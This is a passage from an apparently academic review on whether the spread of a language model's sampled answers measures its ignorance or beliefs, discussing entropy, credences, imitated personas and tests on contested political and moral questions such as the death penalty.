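The entropies are 1 bit and 0.08 bits in every row, so they can't show a researcher which row applies.

Tomov and colleagues prove that any answer distribution over K options is compatible with both zero error and an error of at least log₂ K bits. The error is zero if the true distribution matches the model's. If the only right answer is the one the model gives least often, the model gives it a probability of at most 1/K, so the error is at least log₂ K bits. For the model that gave 12 answers for the death penalty, 6 against and 2 neutral, the error could be zero, or it could be 3.32 bits if neutrality were the only right answer. Variance and within-model agreement have the same limitation as entropy because researchers calculate them from the same shares. Drawing more answers doesn't help because it only measures those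 shares more precisely.

### Tests with estimated answer distributions

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a known probability for each answer. They started with two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated the probabilities from how often each fact appears in the English Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so they took the true distribution to be 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. The new versions, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a quiz collection with one right answer per question.

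The study tested three families of methods on six open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Consistency methods, which include semantic entropy, mostly measure how varied a model's answers are. Internal methods use a small program trained to predict the model's error from its internal activity just before it answers. Ensemble methods measure how much different models disagree. A method's score is the chance that it gives higher uncertainty to whichever of two questions has the larger error, so guessing scores 0.5.

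| Family | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69–0.91 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Internal | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Ensembling was the most reliable type of method on TriviaQA but did no better than guessing on MAQA\*. Semantic entropy's scores fell from 0.73–0.91 on TriviaQA to 0.52–0.59 on MAQA\*. Iterative prompting, a consistency method designed for questions with several valid answers, checks whether a model changes its answer when the prompt includes a wrong one. It did no better than the others. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods gave higher uncertainty when the errors were smaller.

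Entropy also predicted error less well in larger models. On MAQA\*, semantic entropy scored 0.69 for the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) and 0.52 for the largest (27 billion). The smallest model often lacked the knowledge to answer and produced guesses, so a wide spread of answers was a fair sign of ignorance. The larger models had more of that knowledge, and the spread of their answers no longer indicated much about their error. If that trend continues, entropy would be a poor sign of ignorance in today's leading models, which are far larger.

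Post-training increased the models' average error. The post-trained versions resembled the 99–1 model in the example, giving a single answer to most questions even when several were valid.

The experiment's weak point is the true distribution. A model that always answers "heat" when asked for one component of the fire triangle is never wrong, yet its error by this measure is about 2.7 bits because Wikipedia mentions fuel and oxygen about as often. That figure also depends on the probability of 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues assigned to answers that did not appear, to keep the divergence finite. They obtained similar results after counting facts in two other collections of text, but this does not resolve the objection that a model may reasonably give the same correct answer every time.

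Two other studies avoid this objection by accepting any valid answer as correct. Goloburda and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with essential information missing. Uncertainty scores tracked answer quality best when there was a single right answer. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that error rates rose clearly with entropy on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They cite a contrary result by Yang and colleagues, who found that entropy remained a robust measure of a model's uncertainty on questions with several answers. But Yang and colleagues asked models to list all the valid answers at once, which is a different task from giving one answer many times.

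### The missing true distribution

Applying the 50–50 example to the death penalty requires a true distribution. Researchers can calculate one in a simulation. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, invented companies, wrote the rules that decide which ones default on their debts, and hid some of the relevant facts from the models. They could therefore calculate that a particular company had a 12.3% chance of default and compare each model's estimate with that figure. Nobody has comparable rules that generate the right stance on the death penalty.

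Outside a simulation, the evaluator has to choose a reference distribution. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, warn that this reference may be imperfect. They also argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities, including the randomness in the data and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training. These quantities can differ widely for political opinions.

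*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) describes using a model's probabilities to represent how often people in some population would give each answer. Tomov and colleagues' argument applies fully to this use. Excluding the 2% who took neither side, about 67% of Pew's respondents favoured the death penalty and 33% opposed it. Measured against that split, a 50–50 model has an error of 0.09 bits. The error is 1.27 bits for a model that favours the penalty 99% of the time and 3.57 bits for one that opposes it 99% of the time.

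But calling this error ignorance is misleading. A model might state Pew's figures exactly when asked and still oppose the death penalty in every answer, because its post-training rewarded that stance. The divergence measures how unrepresentative the model's answers are, whatever the cause. It also penalises a model for disagreeing with the public about facts, for example if its answers on whether executions deter murder follow the research instead of the public's split on that question.

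Using the split among informed people as the benchmark removes some of the public's factual mistakes, and it fits the definition of a contested question, which requires informed people to disagree. But it is hard to decide who counts as informed. Criminologists know about deterrence, judges about wrongful convictions, and moral philosophers about theories of punishment. There is no reason to expect the three groups to divide in the same proportions, so the result could depend on which group is chosen.

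An exact split isn't always necessary, though. The 99–1 model has a larger error than the 50–50 model whenever the side it almost never takes holds more than about 15% of the true distribution. If every plausible panel of informed people gives each side at least 20%, a researcher can conclude that the 99–1 model is further from informed opinion than the 50–50 model, without settling who belongs on the panel. This works only for large differences between models, so it wouldn't show whether 60–40 is better than 70–30.

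There may be no true distribution of answers on the death penalty, meaning no correct proportion for and against. The divergence from it is then undefined, and neither the 50–50 model nor the 99–1 model is in error, though someone could still object to the 99–1 model's one-sided influence on its users. Entropy also has no errors to predict when both answers count as correct. One of Staliūnaitė and colleagues' collections includes yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", and accepts either answer. All five models scored 100% on these questions.

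Many people would reject this view because they think the death penalty really is wrong or justified. If the question has a correct answer, the truth is 100–0 or 0–100, and high entropy again guarantees some error. But low entropy doesn't show that a model's error is low, because nobody has the answer key needed to calculate its average error on moral questions. A researcher who considers the two sides equally likely to be right should expect an error of 1 bit from the 50–50 model and 3.33 bits from the 99–1 model. The 50–50 model again has the lower expected error, but only because the researcher is uncertain.

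Moral disagreement may not fit either category of uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data of the same kind, although a single observation of another kind would remove it. For example, more records from hospitals that have never used a drug won't show whether the drug works, but a trial could. But it isn't clear what observation of any kind would settle whether executions are moral.

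### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to clarify the question. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which a model generates several interpretations of a question and then answers each one repeatedly. For example, "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could refer to a team or a player. The method counts variation in the answers between interpretations as aleatoric and variation within an interpretation as epistemic.

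This method works badly for value disagreements. If the interpretations are "Should the law allow the death penalty?" and "Should the state carry out executions?", and the model splits 50–50 on both, the method would classify all of the entropy (one bit) as ignorance, even if the model knew every relevant fact and its answers matched a real division among people.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, ignore the answers and measure only how many distinct interpretations a question has and how evenly they are spread. This avoids mistaking a value disagreement for ignorance. It was also slightly better at detecting ambiguous questions, ranking an ambiguous question above a clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for methods that use answers. But Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude fully specified questions with several valid answers, which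 would include a well-worded question about the death penalty. For political research, their method is useful for finding unclear wording before a test begins.

Another remedy is to compare several models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, did this to catch models that repeat the same wrong answer every time. They measured how much more a model's answers resemble each other than they resemble other models' answers, and added this gap to the usual measure of variation. On a set of short factual questions, the chance that a wrong answer from GPT-4o scored as more uncertain than a right one rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

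The method works best when there is one correct answer, because models that have learned it give the same answer, while those that haven't make different mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement need not mean uncertainty when many answers are valid, and that models with similar training data may share gaps. Both problems arise with political opinions. If one model's answers always supported gun control and another's always opposed it, the score would be high even if both models had learned the relevant facts. The five models that all answered that AI is good for society in Triedman and Shmatikov's study would have a score near zero, although their agreement might come from similar training. Comparing models can show that a stance is peculiar to one of them, but not whether that model lacks knowledge.

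Johnson and colleagues estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately by changing how a model is trained. They collect two independent answers to each question, for instance from two experts, and train the model to predict the first answer and then the second after seeing the first. A model that knows a coin is fair still predicts 50% heads after seeing one toss land heads. Suppose instead that it can't tell whether the coin lands heads 90% or 10% of the time. Seeing heads makes the 90% coin more likely, so its prediction for the next toss rises to 82%. The size of this change measures what the model didn't know:

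epistemic variance = P(heads) × [P(heads after seeing heads) − P(heads)]

The result is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 for the unknown coin and zero for the fair one. Johnson and colleagues prove that the method works if the model's predictions of pairs are well calibrated. They tested it on ambiguous images, artificial language and navigation tasks.

This method does apply to value disagreements, because it doesn't assume one answer is right. With pairs of survey respondents in place of tosses, it could distinguish a model that knows the public is evenly divided on the death penalty from one that has no idea what the public thinks. The researcher still has to choose the population, and the result would show only how well the model knows that population's opinions, not whether it understands the arguments. The method also requires special training and many pairs of human answers, so a researcher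 can't apply it to 20 answers from a commercial chatbot.

An easier option is to decide in advance which questions have more than one defensible answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a program to estimate how ambiguous a question is and used the estimate to adjust the predicted chance of error. One of their questions was how many levels there are in the game Pac-Man. Both 256 and 21 are defensible answers, because the game has 256 levels in total but the difficulty stops rising after 21. The predicted chance of error was 73.8% based on semantic entropy alone and close to zero after the adjustment.

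Their program was only moderately good at recognising ambiguity, but a researcher can label political questions as ambiguous or not using other evidence, such as surveys or published arguments by informed people on both sides. These labels don't make entropy a measure of ignorance, though they do give the researcher a reason to expect varied answers to some questions and consistent answers to others. The researcher can then check a model's entropy against that expectation.

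## Whether sampled answers count as beliefs

Suppose a model supports keeping the death penalty in 70% of its sampled answers. A researcher might conclude that the model has a credence of 0.7, meaning that it is 70% sure the state should keep the penalty. A looser conclusion is that the model holds this view. Both go beyond the answer distribution, which only describes what the model writes. To arrive at a credence of 0.7, the researcher has to assume that:

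- the model has something that works like a degree of belief;
- the sampling settings don't distort it;
- the model gives each answer as often as it believes that answer to be right;
- all the answers express one attitude, not the attitudes of several imitated people;
- the question has a true answer for the credence to be about.

The looser conclusion doesn't need an exact number, but it still needs the answers to express one attitude.

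### Whether models have degrees of belief

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that when researchers say a model is 70% confident, most of them mean it literally. Developers who want honest models distinguish between a model that reports its own confidence and one that imitates a well-calibrated person, and this distinction only makes sense if the model has some confidence to report. Keeling and Street take researchers who sample answers to be describing a mental state that helps cause the model's behaviour. Economists often treat credences instead as numbers that summarise an agent's consistent choices, but researchers who sample answers rarely collect such choices.

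They find it plausible, but not established, that models have credences, or degrees of belief. The best argument would be that credences explain what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated environment. Researchers have also trained small programs, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the statement it is reading is true. The probes do better than chance, so the activity carries information about truth. But that information might not function as a belief inside the model, and even if it did, the belief might not come in degrees.

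Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why the usual ways of measuring credence don't work on language models. If a person would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows, they presumably think rain is more likely. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking instead for an internal representation that is accurate, is coherent, works the same way across subjects, and affects what the model writes. Some early probes failed to meet these standards. One method's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts.

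Contested questions are especially hard to study with probes. Testing a probe's accuracy requires an answer key, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will". A researcher would have to develop the probe on settled facts and hope that it also worked on questions like the death penalty. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence that it may not, since the internal pattern for truth can differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

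Still, evidence from inside a model can reveal a gap between what it writes and what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus. A model playing Aristotle, for example, may deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. Prompting a model to play such a role changed its statements but had little effect on its internal representation of truth, though some kinds of retraining did change that representation. As with role-playing, a prompt could change a model's answers about politics without changing its beliefs.

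A less demanding definition of belief avoids the question of what is inside the model. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, say that a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. By this standard, a credence of 0.7 counts as a belief only if it helps to predict something beyond the 70% share of answers from which the researcher calculated it, such as the model's answers to related questions or the advice it gives to someone drafting a sentencing law.

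### Three kinds of evidence for a credence

Keeling and Street then ask whether researchers can measure models' credences, if models have any. They consider stated confidence, repeated sampling and token probabilities.

One objection to using stated confidence is that it is also a sampled answer. A model that outputs "90%" might have output "60%" on another draw, so a single report can't directly reveal its credence. This randomness is not a fatal problem, because a researcher could ask 100 times and see where the reports cluster, and many useful instruments also give slightly different readings each time. A bigger worry is that models learn to express confidence by imitating human writing. A cluster around 95% might reflect only how sure people usually sound about that subject.

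With repeated sampling, researchers treat the share of samples that give an answer as the model's credence in that answer. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 samples, its credence would be about 0.95. Keeling and Street object that this share depends on the temperature, which the user chooses, while a credence should be a property of the model. Sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens cause the same problem. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, with no tokens excluded, would avoid the distortion because these settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned in training.

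That defence works best for a model trained only to predict text. Post-training rewards whole answers for being helpful or acceptable, so the finished assistant's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how a text would continue. Sampling at a temperature of 1 still reflects those probabilities accurately, but there is less reason to think they measure the assistant's confidence in a claim.

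Even with undistorted sampling, Keeling and Street find no mechanism that guarantees a link between the answer distribution and the model's credence. They accept that there might be one, but advise caution until someone describes it.

Token probabilities raise a further problem, because they apply to words, whereas a credence applies to a claim. Suppose a researcher asks "Do executions deter murder?" and the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.50, "Absolutely" with 0.15, "No" with 0.20, "Probably" with 0.10 and something irrelevant with 0.05. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such numbers into a credence:

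| Rule | Credence in the example | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | Ignores other words for yes |
| Add up all the words for yes | 0.65 | Yes and no don't sum to 1, because other words take some of the probability |
| Divide the words for yes by all the words for yes or no | 0.76 | Ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim |

If "Probably" is a possible answer, the researcher has to combine the probability of the word with the degree of confidence it expresses, and there is no obvious way to do this. The token probabilities may also change when the researcher rewords the question, and there is no rule for deciding which wording gives the real credence.

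Sorting whole answers by stance solves part of this problem, since it puts "Yes" and "Absolutely" in the same category. But counting "Probably keep it" as an answer in favour discards the hedge, so a model that always gives this answer would appear to have a credence of 1.

### Testing whether answer shares behave like credences

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) explicitly assume that, at the temperature used in the test, the model gives each answer with a probability equal to its credence in that answer. They call this assumption sampling faithfulness and note that earlier studies of repeated sampling usually relied on it without stating it.

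There are good reasons to doubt that sampled answers count as beliefs. Matta and colleagues themselves point out that a rational agent rewarded only for being right would always give the answer it considers most likely. If a credence of 0.7 is well calibrated, always answering "yes" is right 70% of the time, while answering "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model trained to be right might therefore give the same answer 20 times out of 20 whether its credence was 0.51 or 0.99. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a study of simulated coin flips, also describes how models can have correct information about a distribution but fail to sample from it accurately.

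The shares usually change with the temperature, so the assumption can generally hold at only one setting. Matta and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, while Keeling and Street recommend 1.

Their tests check whether the answer shares obey the rules of probability. The main experiments used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which answered each factual question 16 times. The model's confidence was the share of its answers that matched the most common one. One test asked two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where this architect was born?", then supplied the correct country and asked only for its capital. Confidence shouldn't fall on the second question, which should be easier, but it fell for 31% of the questions. In another test, confidence in the full question should have equalled the product of the confidences in its two steps, but the two values differed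 by 0.257 on average.

Matta and colleagues suggest that a model might fail the test because its credences are incoherent or because its answer shares don't match its credences. In both cases, a researcher can't treat the shares as probabilities of belief. The failure doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, because it might have coherent credences that its answer shares don't match.

A third explanation for some of these failures is that the model's beliefs are coherent but wrong. Suppose the model is almost sure that the architect was born in France, when the correct answer is Kazakhstan. It will answer "Paris" to the full question with high confidence. When told that the country is Kazakhstan, it may split its probability between Astana and Almaty, so its confidence falls even though its beliefs are coherent. The product test has the same weakness, since it also relies on the correct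 first answer. The 31% figure therefore probably overstates how often the model was incoherent.

Rewording a question avoids this problem. When Matta and colleagues asked about the same fact in two ways, the Qwen model's confidence differed by 0.163 on average. Chance could explain much of that, since two batches of 16 answers from an unchanged 70–30 distribution would differ by about 0.13. But in smaller tests of nine other models, the average spread across rewordings ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. Across six models, the spread grew as the number of answers rose from 4 to 16, although differences due to chance should have shrunk.

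Coherence tests suit contested questions because they don't always need a known correct answer. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. Nobody knows, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. If a model agrees 70% of the time that the state should keep the death penalty and 50% of the time that the state should abolish it, those shares can't both be its credences, because they add up to 120%.

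Passing such a test would be weaker evidence, because shares of a population obey the same rules as long as each person is consistent. For example, the share of people who favour both the death penalty and higher taxes can't exceed the share who favour the death penalty. A model that imitated a different consistent person in each answer could therefore pass every coherence test without having a credence of its own.

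### Believing a claim and endorsing a value

*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes belief from other mental states by its standard of correctness, which is truth. "Raising the top rate of income tax would increase revenue" is either true or false, so someone can be 70% sure of it. The question "Should taxes rise?" may be different. Some philosophers think there are moral truths, in which case a person can be 70% sure that taxes should rise. Others think a moral judgment expresses approval or commitment, in which case there may be no truth to be 70% sure of.

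Approval can be strong or weak, but its strength isn't a probability. A person may be certain that they slightly prefer higher taxes, or may strongly prefer them but expect to change their mind after more thought. If 70% of a model's sampled answers favor higher taxes, that share doesn't show which of these cases the model is closer to, or whether it resembles either.

Many political answers also mix factual claims with values. Suppose a model would favour a tax rise only if it increased revenue, and has a credence of 0.7 that it would. If its answers reflected that credence, 70% of them would favour the rise, even though the model was certain of its values. Another model might be certain that the rise would increase revenue but uncertain how to weigh fairness against economic freedom, and give the same 70–30 split.

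A researcher could try to find out whether the answers disagree about a fact or split for another reason by stating in the prompt that the tax rise will increase revenue. If the share in favour goes from 70% to nearly 100%, the answers disagreed mainly about that fact. If it stays near 70%, they split for another reason, such as a conflict of values or chance. The researcher should also add an unrelated fact in a separate test, since any change to the prompt might shift the answers.

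### Other explanations of a 70–30 split

A degree of belief is only one of several things that could produce a 70–30 split:

| Explanation | How it produces the split | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief | The model is 70% sure, and its answers vary in proportion | Stated confidence and answers to logically related questions give similar figures |
| Imitated speakers | Each answer imitates a particular kind of person, who may be certain | Answers within one conversation go together as they do among real people |
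| Indecision | The model has no settled view and finds the arguments closely balanced | It chooses "undecided" when it can, and one relevant argument shifts its answers |
| Noise | Accidents of sampling decide the answer | Irrelevant changes shift its answers, and other models vary on different questions |

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a formal account of imitation. Before post-training, a model has learned from text by many people, whose beliefs, moods and goals the text doesn't label. Its answers work as if it first drew a speaker, z, who fits the conversation so far, c, and then drew that speaker's next words, u:

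p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The integral averages over all the possible speakers. If 70% of them favour the death penalty and 30% oppose it, the model's answers split 70–30 even if every speaker is certain. Two runs can contradict each other because they represent different speakers, and Kang and colleagues don't regard this contradiction as an error.

A second question in the same conversation could help detect such a mixture. Suppose that 80% of people who favour the death penalty also want less immigration, compared with 30% of those who oppose it. A model that imitates a particular speaker in each conversation should show the same difference in its answers to the second question. If its answers instead came from independent degrees of belief on the two questions, about 65% of them should favour less immigration whichever side it took on the death penalty.

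This account fits models before post-training better than it fits assistants. Kang and colleagues say that post-training gives a model a single consistent voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) similarly proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete this explanation is. If it is right, a split in an assistant's answers is more likely to come from one undecided character than from several characters who hold firm but different views.

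Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight post-trained models a survey about whether the world is good, safe and interesting. Each model took it ten times, and the scores were fairly stable. This is weaker evidence for a single character than it seems, because the models answered each item separately and each score was an average of 5 to 15 answers. Such averages would be fairly stable even if each answer came from a different imitated speaker.

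*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) provides stronger evidence that assistants don't simply sample from their knowledge of public opinion. Three post-trained models answered questions from the World Values Survey as a typical member of a country, and separately estimated the percentage of its people who would choose each option. On 37% of questions, a model's most likely answer differed from the option it estimated to be most popular. The average entropy was 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' answer probabilities, 0.83 to 0.87 for their estimates, and 0.77 for people's answers. A model may therefore estimate that opinion in a country is divided and still almost always give the same answer when it responds as a typical member of that country.

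Variation in a model's answers may well be noise, even when each answer is well argued. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 legal questions to three models repeatedly. The models gave inconsistent answers on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. All three were inconsistent on 24 questions, compared with the roughly 11.5 expected if their inconsistency were unrelated. The questions therefore had some effect, but most of the inconsistency was specific to one model. This counts against reading a split in a model's answers as a sign that the question is closely balanced.

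In one of the 24 cases, the models had to decide whether a restriction met a legal standard. They found that it did whenever they upheld the restriction, and that it didn't whenever they ruled against it. Because their reasoning always supported the verdict, it couldn't show which verdict, if either, reflected a settled view.

### Choices made before the first word

Repeated sampling can hide alternatives that a model came close to choosing, so a model that always takes the same side may be harder to interpret than it seems. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a model eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 answers to each prompt at temperature 1 from versions of the model before and after post-training. On every prompt, the post-trained version's most common topic made up a larger share of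 its answers, and it named fewer different topics overall.

They then looked for signs that the post-trained model had chosen a topic before writing. In one experiment, they gave it a general prompt but began its answer with words about a topic from a more specific prompt, such as "Haggis is". The model was less certain of its later words than when the prompt itself asked about haggis, which suggests that the inserted topic conflicted with one it had already chosen. The version without post-training showed the opposite pattern.

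In another experiment, the model answered an open-ended prompt freely and then had to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Before it reported, Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced its stored internal record of the prompt with the record of a prompt about a specific topic. The model could then wrongly report that someone else had written the opening. They produced this mistake in all eight subject areas, though in some only when they made the replacement at particular points. The stored record apparently contained an intended topic, which the model compared with what it had written.

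In repeated sampling, the random draws begin with the first token. Before that, the model performs the same calculation on the prompt every time, apart from small rounding differences. If that calculation settles the stance, every answer will take the same side. Even if the calculation only narrowly favored that side, drawing 1,000 answers instead of 20 wouldn't show how close it was.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested choices of topic, not political stances, and mostly studied one older model. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and random variation in that reasoning could lead the same model to different stances. The results show that models can commit early, but not how often this explains a unanimous political answer.

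A researcher could look for a hidden alternative by starting the model's answer with "The state should keep the death penalty because" and checking whether the model defends the claim or retracts it. But Asvin G. and Lindsey warn that a model's behaviour after an inserted opening isn't the same as its natural behaviour. A fluent argument might show only that the model can continue a text.

The study also gives a reason not to treat low token entropy as confidence in a claim. The post-trained Llama 3.1 70B had a median next-token entropy of 0.02 nats when generating answers, compared with 1.74 nats when processing ordinary web text. Post-trained models' predictions were also more certain when they continued their own text than another model's answer to the same prompt. Some of a model's apparent confidence therefore comes from detecting that the text is its own.

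### Comparison with survey respondents

Survey researchers have long had to deal with answers that may not express an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recounts a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave at another time. His work led to the idea of "non-attitudes", answers people give when they have no real opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

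Non-attitudes can make a poll misleading. Suppose 40% of respondents firmly favour the death penalty and the other 60% choose at random. The poll will show about 70% in favour and 30% against, the same result as if everyone had a firm opinion and 70% were in favour. A second interview would separate the two cases, because about 30% of respondents would change their answer if 60% were choosing at random, and none would if everyone had a firm opinion.

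Zaller and Feldman's theory instead attributes unstable answers to real but conflicting considerations, which come to mind at different times. Suppose 70% of a person's considerations favour the death penalty. If each answer depends on one consideration drawn at random, 70% of the person's answers will favour it. If each answer follows the majority of three considerations, 78% will favour it, and with five, 84% will. So even if the theory is right, the share of answers doesn't directly measure the balance of considerations.

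A model resembles a cooperative survey respondent in several ways. It will usually choose an option even without a settled view, especially when the choice is forced. One answer is a poor guide to the next, and an argument that appears early in an answer may affect its conclusion. A researcher could test Zaller and Feldman's account by having the model list its considerations before it takes a stance. If the considerations drive the answer, their balance should predict the stance, and replacing some of them should change it.

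It is harder to re-interview a model than a person. In a new conversation, the model usually has no memory of its previous answer, so the answers are independent, but it may be imitating a different speaker each time. In the same conversation, the previous answer is part of the model's input, and the model may repeat it to stay consistent. Researchers can also make a model's answers more or less consistent by changing its temperature, a setting that human respondents don't have.

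Consistency is also weaker evidence of an attitude in a model than in a person. If someone gives the same answer in interviews two years apart, they probably have an opinion. A model's consistency may come from post-training instead. That training often relies on human ratings, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some ratings may be non-attitudes. Training could therefore make a model take the same stance every time, even if the raters had weak opinions or none.

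Other signs of a real attitude in people are easier to apply to models. Non-attitudes don't correlate with related attitudes or predict behaviour. If a model opposes the death penalty in every answer, a researcher can check whether it also opposes executing a particular murderer, whether it leaves the death penalty out of a sentencing policy it drafts, and whether it keeps its position when a user argues against it.

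## Tests on cases where people agree and cases where they divide

A model's entropy on a contested question is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to compare it with the same model's entropy on questions that hardly anyone disputes. Researchers ask both kinds of question in the same format and at the same temperature, then check whether the answers vary more on the contested ones. For example, they might ask whether the state should execute murderers and whether it should execute shoplifters. They don't need to know the correct distribution of answers to either question, only that people divide more over executing murderers.

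If a model's answers vary for murderers, where people disagree, but not for shoplifters, where they agree, the variation at least coincides with human disagreement. If its answers never vary, the model takes a side even where people disagree. If they vary for both, the model may be misunderstanding the task or answering at random. A researcher who asked only about murderers could mistake this for sensitivity to controversy.

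### Clear and ambiguous moral dilemmas

The method goes back to a 2023 survey in which Scherrer and colleagues compared 28 models' answers to 687 low-ambiguity scenarios with their answers to 680 high-ambiguity ones. Each scenario offers two actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down and wait or accelerate and hit them. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life.

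GPT-4 generated the clear scenarios, and three annotators judged each one. Scherrer and colleagues dropped those that a majority found ambiguous. For the ambiguous set, they wrote 100 scenarios in which both actions had a drawback, used an older OpenAI model to produce more, and removed duplicates and incoherent cases. The "ambiguous" label therefore came from how the scenarios were designed and did not depend on measured disagreement among people.

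Most of the models favoured the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, had clear preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios. Their average entropy there was 0.7 bits, which corresponds to about an 80–20 split. Four of the seven also tended to prefer the same actions, and all four refused to help the mother die in at least 75% of their answers. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models a leaning that carried over to ambiguous scenarios, but they did not test this.

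Part of the uncertainty may come from how the researchers handled refusals. They recorded a 50–50 split whenever a model gave no valid answer to a scenario under one form of the question, so a model that always refused would have looked maximally uncertain. To limit the problem, they instructed models that tended to refuse not to say that a language model can't answer moral questions.

### Models that only looked uncertain

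Scherrer and colleagues scored entropy within each of the six question forms separately from consistency across them, so they could tell whether a model was unsure or only changed its answer with the form. For example, a model that always picks whichever action comes first would seem unsure whether to run over the pedestrian, although it may have no view on the question.

Three small OpenAI models had high pooled entropy in the clear scenarios, although they were fairly certain within each question form. Scherrer and colleagues read the responses and found that the models changed sides when the order of the options or the template changed. Three other small models, one from Google and two from the research group BigScience, were uncertain even within a single question form, so switching didn't explain their entropy.

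Most models were about as consistent across forms in the ambiguous scenarios as in the clear ones. Whether a model changed sides between forms therefore depended mostly on the model, so a change is poor evidence that a dilemma was hard.

All 28 models are now obsolete, and some had fewer than a billion parameters. Their results don't describe current models, though results from the seven with clear preferences better predicted how later models behaved.

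### Everyday dilemmas and current models

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, which also measured how much people disagreed, in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They took 155 statements based on psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They used Google's Gemini 3 to turn each statement into 16 short requests for advice, each with two possible actions. In one, a manager whose team is panicking about layoffs asks whether to admit their fear or hide it.

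Three people checked whether each request presented a real dilemma and whether it tested the statement behind it, and 2,262 requests passed. To see if the checkers were paying attention, Taubenfeld and colleagues attached the wrong statements to 100 requests, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, then chose the preferable action. The 25 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every request 20 times in free text at temperature 1, and another model matched each answer to one of the two actions.

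In the scenarios where people split about evenly, models chose the same action in more than 91% of their answers on average, or roughly 18 out of 20. All 25 models were far more consistent across repeated answers than people were with each other. Sampling error can't explain this, because a model with a true 50–50 split would show an average agreement of about 59% in batches of 20 answers.

The result also limits how well these models could distinguish clear scenarios from divided ones. Agreement can't exceed 100%, so average within-model agreement could rise by at most nine points from the most divided scenarios to the clearest, compared with a rise of 50 points among people.

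Ten votes measure human division only roughly. A scenario in which 60% of people favour one action will produce a 5–5 vote about a fifth of the time, so some scenarios that looked evenly divided probably lean slightly towards one action. Such a lean is much too small to explain agreement above 91%.

### Whether comparing one model with many people is fair

A person who answered the same question 20 times would probably choose the same action nearly every time. High agreement among a model's repeated answers might therefore show only that the model is more like one person than a crowd.

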